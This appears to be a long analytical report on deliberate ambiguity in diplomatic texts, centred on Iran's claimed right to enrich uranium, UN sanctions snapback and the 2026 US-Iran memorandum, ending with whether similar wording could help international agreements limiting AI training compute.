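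Judges have been wary of the clean hands doctrine, the principle that a party in breach cannot sue. According to Sedehi, the International Court has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases on that ground at an early stage, although it has left open whether the doctrine could affect the final judgment. Sedehi thinks Iran, Russia and China would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith. Galbraith also treats good faith as a possible limit on a state's power to trigger snapback, and compares that power to that of an official who may act once "satisfied" that certain facts exist. Iran would have to show that the Europeans did not honestly believe it was in significant breach, which would be difficult given the size of its stockpile.

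The failed American attempt to restore UN sanctions in 2020 helps distinguish leaving a deal from breaking it. Paragraph 10 names the United States as a participant, and the Trump administration argued that this status was permanent. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, because Trump had announced that he was ending American participation. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were among them, so they had looked beyond the text of the resolution when it suited them. But they had never announced that they were ending their own participation. If every breach ended a state's participation, the breaches each side alleged would leave hardly any participants, and Iran would have lost its own status by 2021.

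Russia also maintains that the old resolutions are obsolete because the IAEA's board closed its questions about Iran's past work in December 2015. But paragraph 12 does not depend on those questions, and the board had found Iran in noncompliance again two months before the notice. Russia further warned that the restored sanctions would last indefinitely, since Resolution 2231 contains no way to lift them a second time. This is correct and a serious criticism of the drafting, but it does not make the notice invalid.

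On the text, the Europeans have the better case, though the unfinished dispute procedure leaves real doubt. No court has ruled on it.

### Iran's duty to suspend enrichment

If the notice was valid, Iran has been under a binding order to suspend all enrichment since 28 September 2025. The order covers every level, including 3.67% under full inspection, and has no end date, because snapback cancelled the expiry planned for 18 October. Paragraph 12 restores the old demands "in the same manner as they applied" before Resolution 2231. At that time Iran was openly enriching despite the demands, with the consent of the six powers, but it no longer has that consent.

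If the notice was invalid, paragraph 8 took effect on 18 October 2025 and Iran has no duty to the Council to stop enriching. Araghchi took this position in a letter published by ISNA (*Araghchi*, 2025), calling any attempt to revive the old resolutions void from the start. Iran would still be bound by the NPT and its safeguards agreement, including the duty to let inspectors account for its material. Whether Iran has a right to enrich does not depend on whether the notice was valid.

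### The United Nations in 2026

UN officials have treated snapback as effective. Rosemary DiCarlo, the under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the Council in December 2025 that the old sanctions "were re-applied" on 27 September (DiCarlo (2025), in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*). The secretariat also restored the sanctions list and the website of the 1737 Committee, which oversees the sanctions. Russia and Iran replied that the secretariat had no authority to decide whether snapback had taken effect. They are right that its view does not bind the Council's members.

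A majority of the Council sided with the secretariat in 2026. The United States held the presidency in March and scheduled a briefing on the committee's work, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia and China blocked the month's programme of work in protest, and on 12 March Russia asked for a vote on whether the Council could discuss the matter. Eleven members voted to go ahead, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting took place.

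Russia's representative told that meeting that the old resolutions had lost their force in 2015, when the Council adopted Resolution 2231, according to a United Nations transcript. In fact, they remained binding until January 2016, six months after the Council endorsed the deal. This gap suggests that endorsing enrichment and withdrawing the prohibition were separate acts.

In June the British representative repeated that six resolutions were back in force. France read out a joint statement in which eight countries, among them Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on every UN member to implement the sanctions (Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026)). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council. The next day Sarah MacIntosh, the British ambassador, told the Council that all states, "including Iran", had to implement the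 resolutions. Vasily Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador, answered that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Tehran under any circumstances, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

Russia and China have been much more successful at preventing enforcement. The 1737 Committee includes every Council member and works by consensus, so a single objection stops it from adding a name to the sanctions list or acting on a violation. It still had no chair in September. In April the two countries rejected the secretariat's candidates for the panel of experts that is supposed to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year, which had 11 votes in favour (AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). Resolution 2231 made it impossible to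 veto the return of the old resolutions, but it gave the committee and the panel no similar protection.

France raised the possibility of a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body for Iran (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Such a body could report violations, but it could not settle whether the resolutions are in force. Sedehi expects many governments to use that disagreement as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

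Security Council Report thinks the best solution would be a Council-endorsed settlement between Iran and the United States that lifts the sanctions again. If the settlement allowed Iran to enrich before the Council had acted, the contradiction of 2014 to 2016 would return, at least for governments that consider the demands restored. The word "terminate" would also be a new problem for the drafters, because Iran, Russia and China could hardly accept a resolution terminating demands that they say ended long ago. The wording of paragraph 8, that "none of the previous resolutions" shall be applied, might be acceptable to everyone, because the Europeans could read it as ending the demands and Iran could read it as confirming that they had already ended.

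## Whether the ambiguity helped

Negotiators used deliberate ambiguity in Security Council resolutions long before the dispute over Iran. The standard example is Resolution 242, which the Council adopted in November 1967, five months after Israel captured the West Bank, Gaza, Sinai and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because "territories" has no "the" before it, Israel could argue that it was allowed to keep some of the land. The French text has "des territoires occupés", or "from the occupied territories", which suggests withdrawal from all of the land.

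The difference between the English and French versions of Resolution 242 was intentional. Byers (2004) reports in *Agreeing to Disagree* that some delegates would accept only the French version and others only the English. Pehar writes in *Diplomatic Ambiguity* that the Arab states and the Soviet Union wanted Israel to leave all the territory it had taken, while Israel and the United States wanted room to redraw the borders. The resolution's record is mixed. Egypt recovered all of Sinai under a 1979 peace treaty that built on it, but governments still disagree about how much of the West Bank it requires Israel to leave.

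### What ambiguity gives and what it costs

Byers developed his account of ambiguity from Resolution 1441, on Iraq's weapons, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and warned of "serious consequences", but left out "all necessary means", the usual formula for authorising force. If inspectors reported further violations, the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. The British government later pointed out that the text did not require the Council to decide anything. When the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq in March 2003, they claimed the Council's authority, which France and Russia denied they had.

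Byers believes all 15 members voted knowing that the text could support both arguments, though each probably thought its own reading was legally correct. He cites press reports that the French ambassador in Washington privately advised the Americans not to seek a second resolution and said the two governments should "agree to disagree". Through other channels, France advised the Americans to rely on their own interpretation.

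Ambiguous wording can limit the loss of a government that cannot get what it wants, and it lets evenly matched governments each claim victory at home. Byers adds that when both legal arguments are plausible, governments can settle the immediate dispute politically and leave the general rule intact. France and Russia feared that without the ambiguity, the United States would justify the Iraq war by a broad doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence, which could have weakened the rules on force everywhere. The 2013 plan gave both sides similar protection, because the United States could let Iran enrich without conceding a right to enrich to every other party to the NPT, and Iran could accept limits without giving up its reading of Article IV.

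Byers calls deliberate ambiguity a safety valve that gains time, but "not a panacea". Resolution 1441 gained about four months. His later article, *Still agreeing to disagree*, identifies five forms of ambiguity in Security Council resolutions and rejects the view that ambiguity is a "design weakness" when states use it deliberately.

Pehar collects the warnings against ambiguity. François de Callières, a French diplomat of the early eighteenth century, thought obscure terms gave a pretext to any ruler who wanted to restart a war. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued that Stalin knew what the Americans expected of the 1945 Yalta agreement on Poland and used its vagueness to cover a deliberate violation. The legal theorist Thomas Franck thought people feel less bound by a rule whose meaning is uncertain. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel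 and the Palestinians, observed that its ambiguities favoured Israel, because the stronger party is better placed to resolve them afterwards.

Iklé's warning doesn't fit Iran well, because deception requires one side to miss the ambiguity. The Americans and Iranians had argued about the right to enrich for years, and each denied the other's reading within hours of the agreement. Kelman's warning is more relevant, because the United States controlled the sanctions that hurt Iran most and from 2018 could reimpose them whatever the text meant.

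Ambiguous wording can also favour one side by fixing where the next negotiation starts. Byers sees this in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which lets states refuse patents on plants but requires them to protect plant varieties in some way. The parties promised to review that provision after four years, and Byers expected the review to favour protection because the agreement as a whole promotes intellectual property. Iran gained a similar advantage in 2013. After the parties wrote that the final agreement "would involve" an enrichment programme, they spent the next 20 months negotiating its size.

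Pehar is more hopeful than the writers whose views he collects. He thinks an ambiguous clause should be "a start of a dialogue", in which the parties compare the beliefs behind their readings and look for common ground. The seven governments never held that dialogue about the right to enrich. The commission they set up under the 2015 agreement dealt with how each side was carrying it out.

### When it tends to work

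Two agreements from the late 1990s show what can go wrong. In the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, on Northern Ireland, the parties committed to the disarmament of all paramilitary groups within two years but set no start date. They also agreed to form a power-sharing government quite quickly. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, expected the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to begin disarming before its political allies in Sinn Féin took office. They relied on a private letter in which Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote that disarmament "should" begin straight away, while Sinn Féin relied on the agreement itself, which did not require an immediate start.

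In *What Happened to Good Friday*, published in the London Review of Books, the former Irish prime minister Garret FitzGerald thought that by 1999 the ambiguity in the Good Friday Agreement had become a trap for both parties. The agreement left unclear who had to act first, so neither could carry it out without conceding the point they had avoided. But FitzGerald was writing at a low moment. The IRA completed its disarmament in 2005, and the largest unionist party and Sinn Féin formed a government in 2007.

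At Rambouillet, near Paris, American and European mediators tried in early 1999 to settle the status of Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Under their draft, an international meeting would decide Kosovo's future after three years, partly "on the basis of the will of the people". The Kosovo Albanians wanted this to mean a referendum on independence, which Serbia rejected. Pehar says the Americans privately assured the Albanians that it did. The draft also gave the foreign official in charge of carrying out its civilian terms the final say on what they meant. Serbia refused to sign, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. Pehar suspects that American officials wanted Serbia to refuse. That is hard to prove, but Serbia had reason to distrust an ambiguous clause that someone else would interpret.

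Outside conditions also matter. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, a study of the water agreement between Israel and Jordan, Fischhendler (2008) found that vague terms became much harder to clarify when politics and the water supply were unstable. The parties stopped treating the clarification as a question about water alone. The difficulty rose unevenly, and past a certain threshold a disagreement could quickly turn into open conflict.

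These cases suggest five conditions under which constructive ambiguity is more likely to succeed:

1. Both sides know that the wording is ambiguous and expect the other to read it differently.
2. The practical duties are exact, so that each side can perform them without settling the disputed principle.
3. Somebody whom both sides accept can check that they have done so.
4. The parties have a way to handle disputes that does not let one side impose its reading of the ambiguous words.
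5. They use the time they gain before conditions get worse.

The list comes from a handful of cases, most of which scholars chose because something went wrong, so it is a guide rather than a tested theory. Resolution 1441 did not meet the second and fourth conditions. Security Council members disagreed about who could go to war and when, and no court had jurisdiction to decide.

### The two rounds of November 2013

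The Geneva talks are a rough test of whether ambiguity made agreement possible, since the first round failed without agreed wording on the right to enrich and the second succeeded with it. There is good evidence that the wording was an obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *Closing in on a Deal with Iran*, written between the rounds, inferred from an American official's comments that language about Article IV had been an "eleventh hour stumbling block". It predicted that the six powers would eventually have to recognise Iran's right to peaceful nuclear activities under certain conditions. The final text recognised such a right to nuclear energy, but did not mention enrichment in the same sentence.

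But other things changed between the rounds. France had objected to the terms on the Arak reactor, and DW's *Nuclear talks break down* (2013) reported that the French foreign minister also wanted to know what would happen to Iran's uranium enriched to 20%. The text of 24 November stopped the main work at Arak and dealt with that uranium. Brookings' *Washington and Tehran find that a nuclear breakthrough is hard to do* listed another possible cause of the first failure, the Israeli government's fierce public attacks on the deal before anyone had announced its terms.

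So the comparison can't show that the wording alone produced the agreement. If the powers had tightened the terms on Arak but asked Iran to renounce its claimed right to enrich, Rouhani could hardly have accepted, because he had just told parliament that the right was a red line. If they had found the ambiguous words but left the Arak terms unchanged, France might have refused again. Neither change would have helped if the Americans had still been telling Iran to import its fuel, as they had in Muscat in 2012. The Americans made a substantive concession when they dropped that demand, which left only a small gap for the ambiguous wording to close.

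A "without prejudice" clause might have closed it too. Both governments would have kept their legal positions, but Rouhani could not have told Iranians that the powers had acknowledged anything. That announcement was useful to him because he had to defend limits on centrifuges to hardliners, and it is probably the best reason for preferring ambiguity to such a clause.

### The limits and the inspectors' record

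The parties largely kept the 2013 plan, and the one notable quarrel about enrichment was over its loosest provision, which allowed Iran to continue its "current" research practices. In November 2014 inspectors reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a newer type of centrifuge, the IR-5, at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, thought that this went beyond current practices. American officials raised the matter with Iran and said that it had stopped, and nobody had to decide whether Iran had a right to enrich.

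The limits in the 2015 deal were stricter.

| Subject | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 of the oldest type, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
| Level of enrichment | Nearly 20% until January 2014, then up to 5% | Up to 3.67% |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kilograms | 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride |
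| Fordow | Four cascades enriching | No uranium; 1,044 centrifuges, either idle or making stable isotopes |

The Obama administration chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Making 25 kilograms of uranium at 93% from natural uranium takes about 5,050 SWU, at Holdren's 202 SWU a kilogram. One of Iran's oldest centrifuges delivers perhaps 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would deliver about 4,550 a year and take about 13 months. Starting with the permitted stock would save Iran about 950 SWU, or two and a half months. But 300 kilograms of the gas contains only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what such a bomb requires, so Iran would still have to enrich a lot of natural uranium in view of the inspectors.

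Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh gas without deciding whether Article IV includes a right to enrich. Between January 2016 and May 2018, the IAEA reported every few months that Iran was within the limits on its centrifuges, enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level. The day after the United States withdrew from the deal, Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

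Iran did exceed one figure, the deal's 130 tonnes of heavy water. It went over twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and then sent the surplus abroad. The deal presents 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, which is less strict wording than a cap of 300 kilograms. As with the IR-5, the problem arose where the drafters had been less exact. It remained small because the inspectors reported it quickly and Iran could correct it in weeks.

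While the United States remained in the deal, its disagreement with Iran over the right to enrich did not stop Iran from meeting the limits. The inspectors' findings concern Iran's compliance with the deal's terms, not whether those terms were strict enough or how Iran would behave after they expired. Iran complained that it did not get the trade it had expected because banks stayed away for fear of other American sanctions.

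### Why the United States left in 2018

President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire, that inspectors could not freely visit military sites, and that the deal did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups in the region. He also cited documents about Iran's past weapons work that Israel had seized and then published a week earlier. He reimposed heavy sanctions although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying, according to *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post.

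When Trump left the deal, he complained that it allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium and, over time, to get close to a bomb. He did not cite the unsettled right to enrich, unclear wording, or Iran claiming more than the text gave it. The drafters had clearly allowed enrichment, and nobody disputed that. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, rejected that permission too, listing 12 demands that included an end to all Iranian enrichment.

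There may still be an indirect connection through the expiry dates. Iran considered enrichment its right and would accept only temporary limits, so the dates may have been the concession that allowed the two sides to leave the right unsettled. Trump's objection to the dates would then be partly an objection to the compromise of 2013. But parties can agree on an end date whatever they think about rights. The Emirates gave up enrichment for the 30-year term of their agreement with the United States, which also left the question of a right open. Iran had 19,000 centrifuges and the Emirates did not, and that difference in bargaining power probably explains more about the dates than the wording does.

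In early 2018, American and European diplomats tried to agree on a supplement that would deal with the expiring limits. Iran did not take part, and the negotiators had not reached agreement when Trump withdrew, less than three years after the deal was concluded. These talks were the closest the parties came to using the time that the ambiguity had gained them.

In July 2019, Iran exceeded the deal's limits on its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment. In January 2020, after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limits on enrichment. President Biden's negotiators tried and failed to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022.

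### The talks and strikes of 2025

When the United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025, they could no longer set aside the question of a right to enrich as easily as they had in 2013. Oman mediated five rounds between 12 April and 23 May. The Americans soon moved from seeking a cap on enrichment to demanding zero enrichment. On the day of the fifth round, Araghchi, by then foreign minister, wrote on social media: "Zero enrichment = we do NOT have a deal."

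The negotiators looked for a formula between those positions. American press reports in early June described a proposal for a regional consortium, in which Iran and its neighbours would share an enrichment plant. If the text had left the plant's location open, each side could have read it in its own way. But Iran insisted on enriching on its own soil, and the parties would have had to settle the location before work could start. According to the same reports, the Americans were also willing to let Iran enrich to a low level for an interim period. Trump then posted that the United States would not allow any uranium enrichment.

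Vague wording can help a government that does not want to say yes or no in public. By June 2025, the United States and Iran had both announced their positions on whether centrifuges would run in Iran, rather than on what to call it. In 2013, they had agreed that centrifuges would run there before they argued about the word "right".

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before a planned sixth round of talks. It said it attacked because Iran was close to being able to build nuclear weapons, which Iran denied seeking. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The strikes damaged the plants and left inspectors unable to account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, but they did not settle the dispute over Article IV. Further talks in February 2026, in which Iran offered its "needs-based" programme, ended when the United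 States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

### The Islamabad memorandum

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April 2026 and then mediated talks on the Islamabad memorandum, an agreement to end the war. Trump signed it in Versailles on 17 June and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Its 14 paragraphs declared the war over, provided for reopening the Strait of Hormuz and lifting the American naval blockade, and gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal.

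Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* reproduces the text as a U.S. official read it to reporters, so small details may be inexact. In paragraph 8, Iran reaffirms that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". The two governments agree to settle what happens to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the "minimum methodology". They also "agreed to discuss the issue of enrichment" and other matters related to Iran's "nuclear needs", based on a "satisfactory framework" that the final deal would have to include.

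The 2026 text mainly postpones the enrichment question. In 2013 the parties wrote that the final agreement "would involve" an enrichment programme, and later argued about what that implied. In 2026 they promised only to discuss the matter. A final deal with no enrichment would have satisfied paragraph 8, as would one with 50,000 centrifuges. That paragraph contains neither the word "right" nor any reference to the NPT, though the drafters had included both in 2013 and 2015. An Iranian leader could not plausibly have told the public that the Americans had acknowledged anything about enrichment.

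The memorandum is still a little ambiguous. Because it lists enrichment beside "other" matters related to Iran's nuclear needs, Iran could argue that the United States had accepted enrichment as one of those needs. The United States could answer that agreeing to discuss enrichment did not mean accepting it as a need. Iran could read "minimum methodology" as letting its uranium stay in the country, while the United States could say that the uranium might have to leave. In paragraph 9 Iran agrees to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, but the memorandum does not describe that status quo. After two rounds of bombing and a year without normal inspections, nobody outside Iran could be sure what it was.

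The memorandum therefore did poorly on the second and third conditions. The 2013 plan was vague about whether Iran had a right to enrich, but it set exact limits for the first six months, with daily inspections at Natanz and Fordow. The memorandum left the question of a right for later and set no interim figures for the number of centrifuges, the uranium stockpile or the enrichment level.

Paragraph 7 created a different difficulty for Iran. In it, the United States commits to ending all sanctions, "including the United Nations Security Council resolutions", as part of the final deal. Iran had maintained since September 2025 that the old resolutions were void, but it signed a text that treats them as still needing to be ended. Iran could reply that it wanted to remove a practical obstacle without admitting that the resolutions were valid. The United States could not end them by itself, which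 may be why paragraph 14 requires the Council to endorse the final deal in a binding resolution.

Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said on 18 June that he had given permission to sign the memorandum despite having a "different view" of what it should contain. He added that future negotiations would not mean accepting "the enemy's position". Postponement made it easier for him to consent, much as ambiguity had helped Rouhani, but it did not let him claim a victory.

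The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated, but negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July to discuss how to carry out the memorandum. The 60 days ran out on 16 August. Extending them required both governments' consent, and the memorandum lapsed without a final deal.

Paragraph 13 helps to explain why. It allowed talks on the final deal to start only once the parties had begun to carry out the terms on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil sales and Iran's frozen money, and made the talks depend on their continuing to do so. Renewed fighting over ships therefore undermined the nuclear talks as well. This makes the ceasefire terms a more likely cause of the lapse than the enrichment clause, which the two governments had little chance to test. But the positions they had taken since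 2025 would have made agreement on enrichment difficult even without the renewed fighting.

### "Three point something percent"

In December 2026, the tenth month of the war, UN secretary-general António Guterres tried to describe a compromise. On 1 December he said that Iran should keep a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under reliable international control, according to RIA Novosti's *Генсек ООН заявил, что Иран должен сохранить право на обогащение урана* (2026). At the Doha Forum that weekend he went further, saying that NPT members had a right to enrich uranium up to "three point something percent", according to the Dominican Republic Post.

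The NPT contains no such figure. Guterres did not explain where he got it, but analysts thought he meant the 2015 deal's cap of 3.67%. He may also have meant the enrichment level of ordinary reactor fuel, which starts at about 3%. According to a Spanish news agency's report, ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026), he said Iran should be allowed to enrich to around 3%, which would be a proposal rather than a claim about the treaty.

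Iranian state media welcomed the first half of the remark. Press TV published *UN chief recognizes Iran's right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026) on 5 December. The next day it published *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026), in which Iran's mission in Vienna denied that the NPT or any other binding instrument capped enrichment at 3%. The mission wrote that Iran could enrich to 20% for medical isotopes and above 20% for naval propulsion. On 7 December Iran added that it was not for Guterres to recognise its right or to say how far the right extended. Zarif had likewise argued before the second Geneva round that the right needed no recognition.

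Iran is correct about the treaty. Its statement that no binding instrument sets a ceiling is more doubtful, because under the European view of snapback, the Security Council's restored demands currently allow Iran no enrichment. Even the Al Jazeera article that corrected Guterres on the figure presented Iran's reading of Article IV as the treaty's content, describing the treaty as supporting a right to enrich uranium.

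If Guterres did take his figure from the 2015 deal, he used it in a way the drafters had tried to prevent with their clause against precedents. A lawyer can apply such a clause, but most people remember a number more easily than a disclaimer. The cap was meant to help keep Iran about a year from a bomb for roughly the first ten years of the deal. Because the treaty doesn't specify how much enrichment is allowed, the cap can now look like the legal limit.

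Neither government gains as much as it might seem from treating the 2015 deal's enrichment cap as the measure of the right to enrich. This reading turns a cap that the United States negotiated as a restriction into an entitlement for every member of the treaty, and it turns Iran's temporary concession into the upper limit of an inalienable right. Exact numbers helped both sides carry out the deal, but they also gave outsiders a way to define what the drafters had deliberately left undefined.

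### Did the ambiguity cause harm later?

The ambiguity arguably made later compromise harder, because the two governments told their publics different things. In 2013 Rouhani wrote to the supreme leader that the powers negotiating with Iran had acknowledged its right to enrich. After that, any Iranian leader who accepted zero enrichment would seem to be surrendering something the country had already won. The US government had told Americans that it had conceded no such right, so a later president could demand zero enrichment without appearing to break a promise about rights. Both governments became freer to harden their positions, and neither had prepared its supporters to accept the other's position.

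On this view, a clear text would have been better even if it had taken longer. If the United States had recognised a right to enrich under inspection, its demand for zero enrichment in 2025 would have been much harder to defend to its allies. If Iran had agreed that it enriched only by consent, it could have traded the programme away later with less humiliation. Instead, the dispute resumed when Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, inspectors had lost access and Israel was ready to attack. Fischhendler's findings about water fit this sequence well. The parties put off clarifying the point when it was relatively easy to do so, and it had become part of a much larger conflict by the time they had to address it.

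Defenders of the ambiguity can reply that both governments had hardened their positions long before Geneva. Iran had demanded recognition of the right as a condition for talks in January 2011, and the two sides had deadlocked over it in Muscat in 2012. The choice in November 2013 was probably between an ambiguous agreement and none. Without an agreement, Iran would have kept its stock of uranium enriched to near 20% and might have finished the Arak reactor. The ambiguous agreements let inspectors account for Iran's declared programme for several years and, from 2016, kept it small.

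A clearer text also probably would not have lasted longer. The American promises to lift sanctions were among the plainest parts of the 2015 deal, and Trump abandoned them while Iran was complying. He could have disowned an explicit right to enrich as well. Recognizing that right also would not have removed Israel's fear of Iran's centrifuges, since Israel had never accepted the plan.

The reply is persuasive about 2013 and the American withdrawal but weaker on the years in between. From July 2015 to May 2018, Iran was meeting the limits, inspectors had access and all seven governments were still in the deal. That was the best opportunity there has been to negotiate what should happen to Iranian enrichment when the limits expired, perhaps by agreeing on a longer cap or on a shared plant and its location. Iran wanted the economic benefits of the first deal before discussing another, and the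 Americans and Europeans began serious work on a supplement only in the last few months, without Iran. The ambiguity made it easier to wait, though it did not force anyone to, because each government could go on believing that its own position would eventually prevail.

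## Whether the same device could settle disputes over AI development

Governments and researchers have begun to argue over who may develop the most capable AI systems and who may set limits on them. As with enrichment, some want assured access to a technology that others think is too dangerous to leave without limits. Their positions are much less settled than those of Iran and the United States were in 2013, and the two sides may not be arguing about the same thing.

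### Who claims a right to develop AI

China has come closest to claiming a right to develop AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) proposed "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, whatever its size or system of government. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

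This claim is weaker than Iran's, because Iran maintains that its right exists, whereas China wrote that countries "should have" theirs. The right China described is also an equal one, and countries would still have equal rights if none of them could train a model above a certain size. A cap on the United States and China alike would therefore be consistent with the initiative. In the same document, China called for AI to remain under human control and supported talks at the United Nations on an institution to govern AI.

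The claim has not grown since. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) uses the word "rights" only for intellectual property and the interests of women and children. It calls on governments to respect national sovereignty, remove "technology barriers" and treat the United Nations as the main channel. According to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), another Chinese plan, from July 2026, covers practical matters such as access to computing power. But *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary from Tsinghua CISS at a Beijing university, still warns against using AI governance for "technological containment". Chinese officials could easily revive the language of rights if an agreement seemed likely to hold their country back.

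The two main General Assembly resolutions on the subject avoid that language. The United States introduced one of them, Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. In it, the Assembly called for "inclusive and equitable access" to the benefits of AI and for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

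China's own text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 78/311, 2024), followed on 1 July. It says member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in developing and using AI. Within nine months, China had gone from "equal rights" in its own document to "equal opportunities" in one that the United States supported. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that the Chinese ambassador praised the American role while attacking a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The change of word may have been a compromise, or it may just be how the United Nations usually writes about development. Either way, Americans can more easily accept "opportunities" than "rights", because it is harder to argue that anyone is owed an opportunity. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI.

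### Who asks for limits

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

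The proposed limits apply to training, the computation that produces a model, and are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. States would also restrict research into more efficient training.

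Whether Iran had broken its promise not to seek weapons depended partly on its intentions, which inspectors could not measure. The draft treaty avoids this problem because unauthorised AI development beyond its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so nobody has to prove what the developer wanted. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

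Others have asked for less specific or less sweeping measures. Al Jazeera reported on 23 November 2026 that António Guterres wanted governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, but opposes a general pause.

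These proposals would limit everyone, or everyone in one country, starting with the developers who are furthest ahead. China objects to being singled out. No government appears to have formally argued that other countries have no right to develop AI, as the United States did with enrichment. A dispute over such a right could still arise as soon as governments began negotiating a cap, because they would have to explain to their publics what they were giving up.

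### Without an Article IV or a suspension order

The negotiators of 2013 borrowed their ambiguity about rights from the NPT. When they wrote that Iran would enjoy its right to nuclear energy under "the relevant articles" of that treaty, each side was repeating words it had accepted decades before. There is no AI treaty to borrow from in this way, so drafters who wanted to mention a right would have to write the language themselves, and a government that denied the right would examine every word.

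The parties to an AI agreement could refer to international law in general, but this would give little to the side claiming a right to develop AI. No general rule forbids states from training large models, so every state is already free to do so. That freedom does not oblige others to sell it chips or leave it alone.

The Security Council has also made no demand about AI development that it could withdraw. One of the main things Iran gained in 2015 was the end of the Council's demands that it suspend enrichment, which the Council could grant with a vote. A state that accepts a cap on AI training gives up a freedom it still has, so it will want something else in return, such as chips, access to other countries' models or the same limits on its rivals.

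### A clause on the 2013 model

The following clause, invented for this report, adapts the wording of the 2013 plan to a dispute between one state that claims a right to develop advanced AI and another that denies such a right.

> A lasting settlement would enable each participant to enjoy the benefits of artificial intelligence for peaceful purposes, in conformity with its international obligations. It would involve a mutually defined frontier training programme for each participant, with practical limits and transparency measures.

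The clause would be useless without an annex, which might contain these terms.

| Subject | Terms for the first six months |
|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Notice | Report any run above 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts |
| Location | Carry out reported runs only at listed data centres, with inspectors present |
| Companies | Each government makes the terms binding on everyone in its jurisdiction |
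| Disputes | Pause a disputed run while inspectors count its operations |

The numbers are also invented, but they keep the proportions of the MIRI draft at a hundred times the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so this annex would stop runs from growing further without forcing developers to make them much smaller. The 2013 plan limited Iran's centrifuges in roughly the same way.

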